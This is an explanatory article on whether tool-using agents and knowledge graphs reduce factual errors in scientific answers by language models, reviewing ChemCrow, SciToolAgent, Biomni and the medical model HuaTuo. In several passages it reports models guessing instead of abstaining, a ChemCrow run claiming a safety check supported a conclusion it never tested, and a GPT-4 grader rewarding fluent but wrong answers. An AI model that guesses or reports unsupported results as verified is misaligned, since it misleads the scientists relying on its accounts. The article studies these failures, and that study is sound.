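# Language Models with Tools and Knowledge Graphs in Science: Do They Make Fewer Factual Errors?

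## Factual errors in science and what grounding is meant to fix

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. Scientists use them to look up constants, name molecules, summarise papers and find references. Some of their answers are false but usually read as well as the true ones. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is fluent and grammatical but "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence".

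Grounding is a family of remedies that make a model's answer depend on an outside source, such as a database, chemistry software or a store of facts, as well as on what the model learned in training. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from training alone, named after the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Whether grounding reduces errors in scientific answers depends a good deal on which errors one counts and how.

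### How a language model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words or a few letters. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Developers set the model's weights during pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text and each error changes the weights slightly.

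OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that training text isn't labeled true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but a particular person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only if it appears often enough in the training text. Otherwise, the model has nothing to work it out from but still produces a plausible date. Many scientific details are like this, such as the dose in one trial or the page range of one article.

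Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's article, turned this into a theorem. They compared writing an answer with an easier job, sorting candidate answers into valid and invalid, and used the model's own probabilities to do the sorting. For a model fresh from pretraining they proved that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

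Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid answers to plausible wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The term δ is miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies, which ordinary pretraining keeps small. The result gives a rule of thumb for facts without a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

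Later training could in principle teach the model to output "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank, guessing is the best policy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. They do not think hallucination is inevitable, because a system could answer only what a question-and-answer database and a calculator cover, and otherwise output "I don't know". Such a system would be fully grounded but could answer very few questions. Practical systems keep the fluent model and attach the database to it, which makes them far more useful but also allows the model to guess.

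### Four kinds of scientific error

The simplest failure is recalling a fact incorrectly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall without tools, gives the heating value of coal coke as an example. The reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The sample wrong answer is 28.0, which a reader could not identify as wrong from its wording.

Wrong computations and conversions are a different kind of error, because fixed rules determine the answer. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) noted in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* that GPT-4 could not reliably multiply 12345 by 98765. In chemistry, similar errors occur with SMILES, a way of writing molecules as text. Letters stand for atoms, brackets enclose branches, and a repeated digit marks the two atoms where a ring closes. Ethanol is `CCO`. A drug-sized example from *BioMedGPT-Mol*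 (2025) is `CCN(CC)CCCC(C)NC1=C2C=CC(Cl)=CC2=NC2=CC=C(OC)C=C12`, and misplacing one digit in it gives a different molecule or no valid molecule. Models also misread these strings. In an example from *MolErr2Fix* (2025), the description calls a six-membered ring a furan, which has only five members.

*ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro but not the newest systems. They converted common names such as "quinine" into correct SMILES only 29.4% to 56.6% of the time, and into the correct IUPAC name, the systematic name that chemists derive from a molecule's structure, 44.5% to 78.8% of the time. Databases and professional software get nearly all of these conversions right. Going from SMILES to the IUPAC name looks much harder. *SpecMol* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave a name that matched the structure in at most 6% of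 cases. The most likely reason for the gap is that a familiar compound's common and IUPAC names often appear together in training text, while a model has to work through a bare structure atom by atom.

Some of these errors become less common, even without an outside source, when models write out intermediate reasoning before answering. In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026), the reasoning version of one model, OLMo, hallucinated in 16.2% of cases, compared with 31.2% for the ordinary version. A tool that seemed essential for a 2023 model may therefore add less to a current one.

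Invented and misattributed references are another kind of factual error. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 fabricated citations from papers accepted by a leading AI conference. One of them combines a real preprint number with the wrong title and authors, so the link leads to a different paper. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that 146,932 non-existent references entered four large collections of papers in 2025. A real reference can also fail to support the sentence it follows.

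The last kind of error is a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. One clinical trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide beat placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. A model's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. The summary has the right drug and disease, but it omits the dose, the comparison with placebo and the 26-week period, and adds a claim of safety.

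In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models had the source in the prompt, but summaries from six of the ten were still significantly more likely than the abstracts to contain broad conclusions. Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Summaries from the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts in this respect. Supplying the source therefore does not prevent overly broad conclusions by itself, although the choice of model matters.

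### Three routes from an outside source to an answer

**Calling tools while answering.** In a tool call, the model writes a request, and a separate program executes it and returns the result to the model as text. The request often goes through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests between programs. An agent is a model that makes such calls in a loop. Bran and colleagues describe the loop in ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent. The model writes a line of reasoning, then the name of a tool and its input. It stops generating text while the program runs the tool. The program returns the result under the heading "Observation", and the model either makes another call or gives its final answer.

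In principle, tools can remove nearly all errors of computation and conversion, since a calculator or a name-to-structure program gives an exact answer to a well-formed input. A database query can replace a recalled fact, and a literature search can replace an invented reference with a real one. But the model still picks the tool, writes the input and interprets the output, and it can make errors at each step. Bran and colleagues warn that a flawed input makes any tool useless and that a faulty tool can mislead the agent. Jackson and colleagues add that searching well takes prior knowledge, because a model that doesn't recognize an acronym will search for the wrong thing. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds nothing, a model that learned to guess under the usual grading will still be rewarded for guessing. These tools also don't correct overstated conclusions, because they don't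 check whether a summary has kept its source's qualifiers.

**Looking facts up in a knowledge graph while answering.** A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples of two entities and the relation between them, such as (glucose, *has formula*, C₆H₁₂O₆). Software finds the entities in the user's question, matches them to entries in the graph, fetches the triples around them and adds those triples to the prompt before the model answers. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching relevant material and adding it to the prompt. *LLMs4All* (2025) recommends a similar method for describing molecules, in which a system that recognises "glucose" would take the formula from a structured database.

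Knowledge graphs are best suited to correcting wrongly recalled facts, as long as the graph contains the fact, the fact is correct and the software matches the right entity. They mostly can't help with calculation. A graph can hold the SMILES string for quinine, but it cannot derive one for a molecule that nobody has entered. Graphs improve references only if each triple includes a record of the paper it came from. They may make overstated conclusions worse, because a triple such as "dulaglutide, *treats*, type 2 diabetes" has no room for a dose, a comparison or a period of 26 weeks. Unless the graph stores those qualifiers separately, the model won't get them from the graph.

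**Training the model on text made from a knowledge graph.** Developers turn the graph's triples into sentences or question-answer pairs, then fine-tune a model on them. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. HuaTuo, a Chinese medical model, is an early example. Strictly speaking, this is not grounding, because the trained model answers from parametric knowledge without using the graph. Correcting the graph therefore doesn't change the model's answers until someone retrains it.

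Training a model on triples from a knowledge graph is also meant to fix wrongly recalled facts. It might help with facts that appear only once in the original training data, because the new training text can repeat them. But the evidence that models learn facts well this way is discouraging. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites several studies in which language models struggled to acquire new factual knowledge. Kalai and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered the rate of hallucination and later raised it. Training on triples also doesn't provide a calculator or a list of real papers, so errors in conversions and references remain roughly as common as before. The dulaglutide problem carries over from the graph to the training text.

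### What counts as fewer errors

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It does not separate a wrong answer from an honest blank, and the difference can be very large. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports these results for two of its models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

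By accuracy the older o4-mini is slightly better, yet it produced almost three times as many false answers.

A model's accuracy and its hallucination rate can also rise together. In September 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which also include partial answers and abstentions. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose by only about 2 percentage points, from about 22% to about 24%. The newer model gave more answers of both kinds because it declined less often.

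Long answers can also be measured by the number of false statements in each. Suppose an ungrounded model writes five statements, one of them false, and the same model with a search tool writes twenty, two of them false. The share of false statements falls from 20% to 10%, but the number per answer doubles. If a study checks only the final numerical result in each answer, its accuracy figure will reflect neither change.

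Citation support means that a cited source backs the claim attached to it, which is separate from whether the source exists. *MuninAI* (2026) credits this distinction to an earlier checking framework, CiteTracer. A search tool could nearly eliminate invented references without improving support. Support also differs from truth, since a faithful citation of a mistaken paper supports a false claim. A claim can also be true but unsupported. Alansari and Luqman describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but the reference text does not contain it, so it counts as a hallucination under their definition. A study that scores answers against supplied documents can therefore reach the opposite result, for the same sentence, from one that scores them against real-world facts.

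### Kinds of evidence

Demonstrations judged by experts, such as ChemCrow's, show whether a system can do realistic work, but they usually include too few tasks to establish an error rate. Work on HuaTuo is relevant to the training approach. Benchmarks test models that query a knowledge graph on many questions with known answers, but a higher score may be due to a better model and have little to do with the graph. Paired tests address this by running the same model on the same questions with tools and without them (the no-tool baseline). They can also reveal questions that the model answered correctly without tools but incorrectly with them. Other studies trace a wrong answer to the step that caused it, such as the search, the tool's input or the reading of the result. Audits examine published papers and systems in everyday use, where nobody chose the questions in advance and the cause of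 an error is often hard to establish.

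## Demonstrations judged by experts: ChemCrow and later chemistry agents

ChemCrow is a chemistry agent that researchers at EPFL and the University of Rochester built around GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. *ChemCrow* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, preprint, April 2023) described 13 tools and 12 test cases. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2024 described 18 tools and 14 evaluation tasks. The researchers gave the system realistic problems, tried some of its plans in a laboratory and asked chemists to judge its answers.

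### How ChemCrow works

The tools fall into five groups. Search tools query the web and scientific papers. Molecule tools convert a name to a SMILES string, calculate a molecular weight, find a price or check for patents. Reaction tools predict what a mixture will produce, plan a route to a target and send the plan to a laboratory robot. Safety tools check for explosives and controlled chemicals. The standard tools are a Python shell, which runs code the model writes, and a tool for asking the user questions.

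Some of these tools are much more reliable than others, and an answer that comes from a tool can still contain a language model's guess. RDKit, the software behind the weight tool, calculates an exact answer from a structure. The reaction predictor is itself a neural network, so its output may be wrong. The literature tool uses a language model to summarise the passages it finds. In the safety summary, GPT-4 may fill gaps in data from the chemical database PubChem, but must label what it adds.

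Bran and colleagues give GPT-4 a description of each tool and have it write each step of the loop under fixed headings: "Thought" for its reasoning, "Action" for the tool's name and "Action Input" for the text to pass to the tool. This format comes from an earlier method called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting.

The researchers published logs of their experiments in ur-whitelab's *ChemCrow-runs*. One task asks for the boiling point of the reaction product of ethanol and isoamyl acetate, a compound that smells of bananas. The prompt also prescribes a method, which is to predict the product and then look up its boiling point by CAS number, a registry number that identifies a compound across databases. GPT-4's first output didn't fit the format, so the program returned an error message and the model started again. It then made five calls:

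| Tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Name to SMILES | isoamyl acetate | `CC(=O)OCCC(C)C` |
| Name to SMILES | ethanol | `CCO` |
| Reaction prediction | the two strings together | `CC(C)CCO` |
| Molecule to CAS number | `CC(C)CCO` | 123-51-3 |
| Web search | boiling point of CAS 123-51-3 in Celsius | 130 °C |

ChemCrow's final answer was 130 °C, which is about right for isoamyl alcohol, the molecule in the third row. GPT-4 didn't have to recall any of these facts from memory, but the answer is incomplete. Without tools, GPT-4 replied that the two compounds don't normally react, but that with an acid catalyst they would give isoamyl alcohol and ethyl acetate, which boil at 131.1 °C and 77.1 °C. The prediction tool had returned only one product, and ChemCrow didn't check for another. Bran and colleagues had told it to favour tools over its own knowledge, to demonstrate the benefit of tools,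 and that instruction probably kept it from giving the better answer here.

In a different log, before making an insect repellent, GPT-4 ran a safety check on the product and its ingredients. It entered a structure and two chemical names as one string, which doesn't identify any compound. The tool's output was that the molecule was not known to be explosive, and GPT-4 wrote in its final answer that neither the reactants nor the product were known to be explosive. That statement is true, but the check gave no evidence for it.

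### Compounds made in the laboratory

In its best-known results, ChemCrow synthesised the insect repellent DEET and three organocatalysts, small organic molecules that speed up reactions. It did this through RoboRXN, a robotic laboratory at IBM Research that accepts instructions over the internet. Bran and colleagues report in the supplement that mass spectrometry found the expected molecular mass in all four cases. An impossible step in any of the plans would probably have shown up at this stage, so these results are stronger evidence than a favourable opinion of a written plan.

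They were also fairly easy targets. All four compounds were already known, IBM's software planned the routes, and Bran and colleagues concede that a person with access to the same tools would probably have got the same result. ChemCrow's contribution was to connect the tools. IBM's software often produces procedures that the robot rejects, for example because they use too little solvent, and ChemCrow revised them until the robot accepted them. Bran and colleagues write that this removes the need for human intervention. In the log for one catalyst, however, the run stopped because the robot didn't recognise an ingredient, and a user typed a rule for renaming it.

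The researchers also used ChemCrow to find a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light at particular wavelengths. A user gave the agent data on 20,247 combinations of chromophores and solvents and asked for a molecule whose absorption peaks at 369 nm. ChemCrow wrote code to clean the data and train a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees. It then suggested one of 35 candidate molecules, none of which appeared in patents or PubChem. Chemists made the molecule and measured its absorption peak at 336 nm.

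The prediction missed by 33 nm, about what one would expect given the random forest's typical error of 37 nm on the existing data. The chemists made only one of the 35 candidates, so it is hard to tell how much the agent's choice contributed or how close a random pick would have come.

### Fourteen tasks and four chemists

ChemCrow runs on GPT-4, so GPT-4 without tools is a natural baseline. Bran and colleagues gave both systems 14 tasks in synthesis, molecular design and chemical logic, and told the model without tools to act as an expert chemist. Four chemists scored the answers for correctness, quality of reasoning and task completion.

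The researchers tried to hide which system had written which answer. They shuffled the order and had a model rewrite ChemCrow's output as ordinary prose, since a list of tool calls would have identified it. They also turned chemical names into drawings, which was difficult for some of GPT-4's answers because the names didn't match the reactions described in the text. Someone had to decide what such an answer meant before the chemists could mark it, so the scores partly depend on that person's interpretation.

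The 2023 preprint gives these average scores out of 10 from human evaluators:

| | GPT-4 alone | ChemCrow |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.79 | 9.25 |
| Task completion | 6.87 | 9.62 |

Later work, including *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, tends to repeat these numbers, but they come from the first, smaller evaluation. The journal article charts the four chemists' scores, and ChemCrow again leads on correctness and completion. The two systems performed similarly on reasoning, according to the results section, although the article's conclusion lists reasoning among ChemCrow's advantages. Similar reasoning scores would be expected, because both systems use the same model to reason. The tools seem to have corrected facts without making the model reason much better.

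In the preprint, most of GPT-4's errors were wrong molecule names, wrong SMILES strings or wrongly predicted reactions, many of which a database or a specialised predictor can fix. But some of ChemCrow's lead on completion reflects its access to data rather than fewer errors. One task asked for a route to the cholesterol drug atorvastatin and the cost of the ingredients. ChemCrow looked up the prices, while GPT-4 replied that it could not provide them. GPT-4's reply was incomplete, but it contained no false price.

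GPT-4 alone did better on easy tasks with well-known molecules, such as DEET and paracetamol. Bran and colleagues explain that GPT-4's training data contained everything these tasks required, so it could answer more fully from memory than ChemCrow did with its tools. ChemCrow's advantage was clearest on complex tasks and less familiar molecules, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts.

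Even a correct tool result could lead to a false answer. To test reproducibility, Bran and colleagues ran one task five times. It asked which products form when a molecule with a triple bond reacts with each of two catalysts, and why the products differ. The reaction predictor returned the right SMILES strings every time, but in two of the five runs GPT-4 described `CCc1ccc(Cl)cc1` as a trans-alkene and based its explanation of the two catalysts on this mistake. The molecule is not an alkene, because it has no double bond between carbon atoms outside its aromatic ring.

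All five runs also called the other product a cis-alkene. "Cis" and "trans" describe whether groups lie on the same side of a double bond or on opposite sides. This product is neither, because its double bond is at the end of a chain. In one log, the mistake probably came from a web search that returned the general rule that the catalyst produces cis-alkenes, which GPT-4 then applied to an exception. GPT-4 without tools made the same mistake. The chemists nevertheless gave ChemCrow an average of 9.5 and GPT-4 an average of 9.9 on this task, according to the preprint's appendix, so they either missed the mistake or considered it minor.

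### The GPT-4 grader

Because expert time is expensive, Bran and colleagues also had a model grade the answers. They told a separate copy of GPT-4, called EvaluatorGPT, to act as a teacher marking two students. In the preprint, it rated ChemCrow and GPT-4 about equal on average, although the human evaluators had found a gap of more than four points in correctness. In the journal version, it preferred GPT-4's answers, while the chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow's.

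The clearest example is Takemoto's catalyst, one of the four compounds that the robot made. ChemCrow proposed a single-step route from the same two ingredients that the robot had used. GPT-4 alone proposed a long route that includes unnecessary steps and doesn't lead to the compound. The grader gave GPT-4 the higher mark and wrote that its answer "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis".

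Bran and colleagues conclude that a model which lacks the knowledge to solve a problem also lacks the knowledge to mark it, and ends up rewarding answers that look fluent and complete. The individual gradings mostly fit this explanation:

- **Boiling point.** The grader gave ChemCrow 7 and GPT-4 9, and correctly noted that ChemCrow had wrongly assumed a single product. GPT-4 knew the relevant chemistry here, and its grading was reasonable.
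- **Atorvastatin.** In the preprint, the grader gave ChemCrow 9 and GPT-4 6. It criticised GPT-4 for leaving out prices and specific ingredients, but did not mention that GPT-4's route fails to produce the drug.
- **Two catalysts.** The grader took a mark off ChemCrow for "minor inaccuracies" in its SMILES strings, which were in fact correct. It found no weaknesses in GPT-4's answer, which contained the cis-alkene mistake.

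The comparison with the chemists is not entirely fair to the grader, because its prompt in the preprint limited it to judging the clarity of the thought process and whether the answer addressed the whole problem, while the human evaluators scored correctness separately. An instruction to check the chemistry might have helped, but probably not much with Takemoto's catalyst, since the grader was the same model that had written the faulty route.

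Without reference answers, a model's marks are therefore weak evidence of factual accuracy, including in studies of whether grounding reduces errors. If the grader gives polished answers higher marks, a large fall in factual errors can look like no change, as it did in the preprint. Using the same model to answer and to grade makes the problem worse, because the grader will tend to accept errors it would make itself.

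Giving the grader a correct answer to compare against should help, because it then relies less on its own knowledge of chemistry. This works best when a question has only one right answer, but a molecule can have many valid synthesis routes. The evaluation of SciToolAgent, a later system, used reference answers, but the paper does not report how often the grader agreed with human experts. It is therefore still unclear how much reference answers improve the grading of scientific work like this.

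Newer models also know more chemistry than GPT-4 did. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* introduced ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 questions with answers. The best models it tested outperformed the best human chemists in the study on average, although they failed some basic tasks and were overconfident. A current model would probably catch many of the errors GPT-4 missed as a grader, but it could still overlook the mistakes it tends to make itself.

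### What 14 tasks can establish

ChemCrow showed that a language model could choose suitable chemistry tools, give them usable inputs and combine the results into plans that worked in a laboratory. Its evaluation covered only 14 tasks, far too few to show how often the system fails. Even if ChemCrow had answered all 14 perfectly, and the tasks were a random sample of chemists' questions, its true error rate could still be as high as 19%. A system that is right 81% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 14 out of 14. Four chemists rated each answer, but the 56 ratings don't enlarge the sample because they cover the same 14 answers.

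Bran and colleagues worked with chemists to write tasks that test the use of chemistry tools, rather than sampling tasks at random, so the tasks suited a system that had such tools. They acknowledge a possible bias in task selection. The baseline is a 2023 model. A current model would probably do better without tools, which would leave fewer errors for the tools to correct, at least on tasks that depend on well-known facts.

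Other groups cannot easily repeat the experiment. The public version, ur-whitelab's *ChemCrow*, omits some tools because of restrictions on their use and, according to its documentation, will not give the same results as the paper. Low scores in later retests may therefore be partly due to the missing tools.

### Coscientist and SciToolAgent

Boiko and colleagues developed a similar system, Coscientist, at about the same time. It combines several language models with tools for searching the web, reading documents and running code. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) describes it as designing, planning and carrying out experiments, such as the synthesis of ibuprofen and two common reactions for joining carbon atoms. Coscientist focused on cloud laboratories, which scientists operate remotely, while ChemCrow covered a wider range of tasks.

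ChemCrow describes every tool in its prompt, which is practical for 18 tools but unwieldy for hundreds. *SciToolAgent* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a knowledge graph to choose among more than 500 tools from biology, chemistry and materials science. The graph stores facts about the tools, such as what each one does, what input it needs and which tools can use its output. It is meant to prevent errors in choosing and combining tools, and does not supply scientific facts for the answer.

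The software first converts the question, *q*, and the description of each tool, *T*, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. It uses these to calculate a similarity, *S*(*q*, *T*), and picks the five tools that best match the question. For each of these tools, *Tᵢ*, it looks up to three links away in the graph for a useful companion, *Tⱼ*. It then scores each pair by

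*S*(*q*, *Tᵢ*) × *S*(*q*, *Tᵢ* ⊕ *Tⱼ*)

where *Tᵢ* ⊕ *Tⱼ* means the two descriptions joined together. The first factor is high when the original tool matches the question, and the second when the pair does. The ten best-scoring tools go to a language model, which arranges the ones it needs in order. Other model calls prepare the inputs, retry failed steps and write the answer.

In one demonstration, a user asked for metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals) that remained stable above 400 °C, absorbed enough carbon dioxide and cost less than ¥100. The price tool accepts only CAS numbers, but the crystals came as structure files, so the agent had to convert each file to SMILES and then to a CAS number before it could look up the price. The links between tools matter here because the user mentioned neither conversion, and a search based only on the request's wording could easily miss the conversion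 tools. The graph records which formats each tool accepts and produces.

Ding and colleagues tested the system on 531 questions, of which 152 needed one tool and 379 needed several. Using GPT-4o, it answered 94% correctly, about 10 points more than the competing agents. On the questions that needed several tools, it beat plain ReAct by about 20 points. It also beat ChemCrow by 10 to 12 points, after the researchers had given ChemCrow the full set of tools. All these agents used the same model and had the same tools, so the gaps mainly reflect how well they chose and used the tools. This suggests that many of ReAct's errors came from poor planning, which a better database of chemical facts wouldn't have fixed.

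The 94% is harder to interpret. GPT-4o wrote the questions from descriptions of the tools, so every question had a suitable tool. It then ran the relevant tools to produce reference answers, which three experts reviewed, and compared each agent's answer with the reference. Grading against a reference avoids the main weakness of ChemCrow's grader, but where a tool makes a prediction, the reference answer may be that same prediction. An agent that repeats a tool's mistake would then count as correct unless a reviewer had caught the mistake. Ding and colleagues also did not test GPT-4o without tools, so their results do not show how many errors the tools removed.

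### Biomni

Biomni applies the same general approach to biomedical research. The 2025 preprint *Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues) describes a version with 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. *Science* published a paper on the system in July 2026, and Technology Networks' *AI Co-Scientist Created To Accelerate Biomedical Research* reports that more than 10,000 laboratories were already using a prototype. The system has changed since the preprint, and Refractor's *First 'co-scientist' agent set to rapidly accelerate biomedical discoveries* lists 82 tools, 108 software packages and 68 databases at launch. The results below come from the preprint and may not match the current system's performance.

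Biomni first selects tools and databases that seem relevant, then drafts a plan and revises it as results come in. ChemCrow makes one tool call at a time, whereas Biomni writes a short program for each step. The program can repeat an analysis over hundreds of files or combine several tools. To query an online database, Biomni passes a question in ordinary language to a function that uses a language model to translate it into a formal query. The facts come from the database, but the model can still write a query that retrieves the wrong ones.

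Huang and colleagues tested Biomni on multiple-choice questions, which can be graded without an expert or a model. On LAB-Bench questions that require searching biological databases, Biomni scored 74.4%, compared with 74.7% for human experts and 40.8% for a simpler agent that combined ReAct with code. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it scored 81.9%, compared with 78.8% for the experts. The researchers had used 45 other LAB-Bench questions to improve the tools and database connections, which gave Biomni some advantage on this kind of question.

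They did no such tuning for Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects. On 52 of its biomedical questions, Biomni scored 17.3%, the simpler coding agent 12.8% and the underlying model without tools 6.0%. That is about nine correct answers for Biomni and three for the model alone, so the sample is too small to measure the improvement precisely. The simpler agent achieved more than half of the gain, which suggests that access to code and tools mattered at least as much as Biomni's design.

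The preprint also includes eight new tasks based on real research, such as diagnosing rare diseases and identifying cell types. Biomni's average relative gain was 402% over Claude Sonnet 3.7 without tools and 43% over the simpler coding agent. The 402% gain may be less impressive than it sounds. For example, a rise from 2% to 10% correct is a relative gain of 400% but leaves 90% of the answers wrong. One or two tasks on which the model alone scored close to zero can also dominate an average of relative gains.

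Open-ended analysis is harder to test than multiple choice. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a 2026 review, cites BixBench, which has 205 open questions based on 61 realistic bioinformatics scenarios. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only about 15% to 21% of them correctly. Those models are now old, but the review's explanation still applies, which is that a real analysis involves choosing a method, checking its assumptions and recognising uncertainty, as well as knowing the biology.

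In one of Biomni's own demonstrations, a researcher gave it 458 files of glucose and body temperature readings from wearable sensors on 30 people. Biomni inferred mealtimes from rises in glucose, ran a ten-step analysis, and reported that temperature rose by an average of 2.19 °C after meals, and by as much as 15.56 °C in one person. A 15 °C rise in core body temperature would be fatal, so the sensor was probably measuring something else, such as a change in the surroundings or someone putting the device on. Huang and colleagues nevertheless present the differences between people as evidence of different metabolic types. Biomni used real data, but neither the agent nor the researchers flagged the implausible result.

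Biomni's developers stress that a scientist must check its work because it can produce plausible but wrong results, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Newer tests also evaluate how an agent reaches its answer. One is BiomniBench, from May 2026, which bases its task categories on 32,014 queries that people had submitted to Biomni, according to Scripps AI Enablement.

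## HuaTuo: training a model on facts from a knowledge graph

Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology released HuaTuo in April 2023. It answers only from knowledge stored in its parameters, whereas ChemCrow and the later agents look things up while answering. HuaTuo's results therefore bear on whether learning facts from a graph reduces a model's errors.

### From graph records to training text

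Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built HuaTuo (华驼) from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta trained mostly on English text. They took medical facts from CMeKG, a Chinese knowledge graph of diseases, drugs and symptoms. A copy of CMeKG listed on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, contains 140,000 entities and nearly 700,000 relations.

The researchers first sampled records from the graph. Each record collects the facts about one entity, so the record for liver cancer lists drugs such as sorafenib and risk factors such as cirrhosis. They then used a model through OpenAI's API to write more than 8,000 question-and-answer pairs based on the records, and fine-tuned LLaMA on the pairs.

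In one of the pairs, a patient with migraine asks about treatment. The answer mentions drugs for acute attacks and for prevention, without naming any, and also discusses sleep, alcohol, smoking, acupuncture and massage. Wang and colleagues do not print the record behind this pair, so readers can't tell how much of the advice came from CMeKG and how much the OpenAI model added.

The pairs also cover only a small part of the graph. Even if each of the 8,000 pairs were about a different entity, they would cover about 6% of the 140,000 entities in the Ecosyste.ms copy. For the other entities, HuaTuo has only what LLaMA had already learned.

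HuaTuo is easy to confuse with HuatuoGPT, a separate model from Shenzhen also named after the ancient physician Hua Tuo. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained HuatuoGPT on ChatGPT's output and real doctors' replies to patients (*HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*, 2023). Chen, Wang and colleagues trained its first successor on about 5.25 million medical documents (*HuatuoGPT-II, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs*, 2023), and Chen, Cai and colleagues trained the second on exam problems with checkable answers (*HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, 2024). The HuatuoGPT models score far higher than HuaTuo, but none of these projects tests what training on a knowledge graph adds. The Harbin team later renamed HuaTuo to BenTsao, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, and some later tests list it under that name.

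### The metformin record

Wang and colleagues print three sample records from CMeKG, and the one for metformin, a common diabetes drug, is badly wrong. It correctly lists diabetes and obesity as uses, but it classifies metformin as an anti-tuberculosis drug and includes doses of two tuberculosis drugs, rifampicin and isoniazid, in its list of ingredients.

This probably happened because someone, or some program, merged the entries for two medicines. One name in the record is the Chinese brand name for Glucophage, which is metformin. Another, *Yifupian*, is a tablet that combines rifampicin and isoniazid. The English translation printed beside the record also mistranslates rifampicin as isoniazid and isoniazid as pyrazinamide, a third tuberculosis drug.

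The liver cancer record has a less obvious fault. It lists sub-Saharan Africa as the only region where the disease is especially common and leaves out East Asia, which has more cases than any other region. A model that learned this would mislead Chinese patients about their risk.

The researchers may or may not have sampled the metformin record for training, and even if they did, the OpenAI model may have left the tuberculosis drugs out of the pair it wrote. But the paper describes no medical review of the records or the pairs, so an error like this could have gone unnoticed. An (2023) points out in *Construction and application of Chinese breast cancer knowledge graph* that a general medical graph is so large that reviewing every triple by hand is difficult.

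### What the five annotators measured

To test HuaTuo, Wang and colleagues wrote a set of questions that might come up in Chinese medical conversations. Five annotators with medical backgrounds rated the answers of four models, in mixed order, for safety, usability and smoothness, from 1 (not acceptable) to 3 (good). Safety meant that an answer contained nothing that could put the user in danger, such as a wrong drug. Usability meant medical expertise, and smoothness meant the quality of the language.

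| Model | Usability | Safety | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuaTuo | 2.12 | 2.88 | 2.47 |
| LLaMA | 1.21 | 2.93 | 1.58 |
| Alpaca | 2.05 | 2.64 | 2.30 |
| ChatGLM | 1.93 | 2.59 | 2.41 |

LLaMA, which had no medical training, scored highest on safety. It often just rephrased the question, which avoided the risk of recommending the wrong drug. A high safety score therefore doesn't show that a model has much medical knowledge.

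HuaTuo and Alpaca both have much better usability scores than LLaMA. Alpaca is LLaMA fine-tuned on general instructions, with no medical graph, and it closed 92% of the gap between LLaMA and HuaTuo. Most of HuaTuo's improvement could therefore come from learning to answer questions at all. The remaining difference is 0.07 points on a three-point scale. The paper doesn't give the number of test questions or the spread of the ratings, so this difference may be noise.

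The safety scores are somewhat more encouraging. HuaTuo scored 0.24 points higher than Alpaca and was at least as useful, as we would expect if it made fewer dangerous errors. But cautious wording could have the same effect. The migraine answer in the training data names no drugs, and a model that learned to write that way would rarely name a wrong one.

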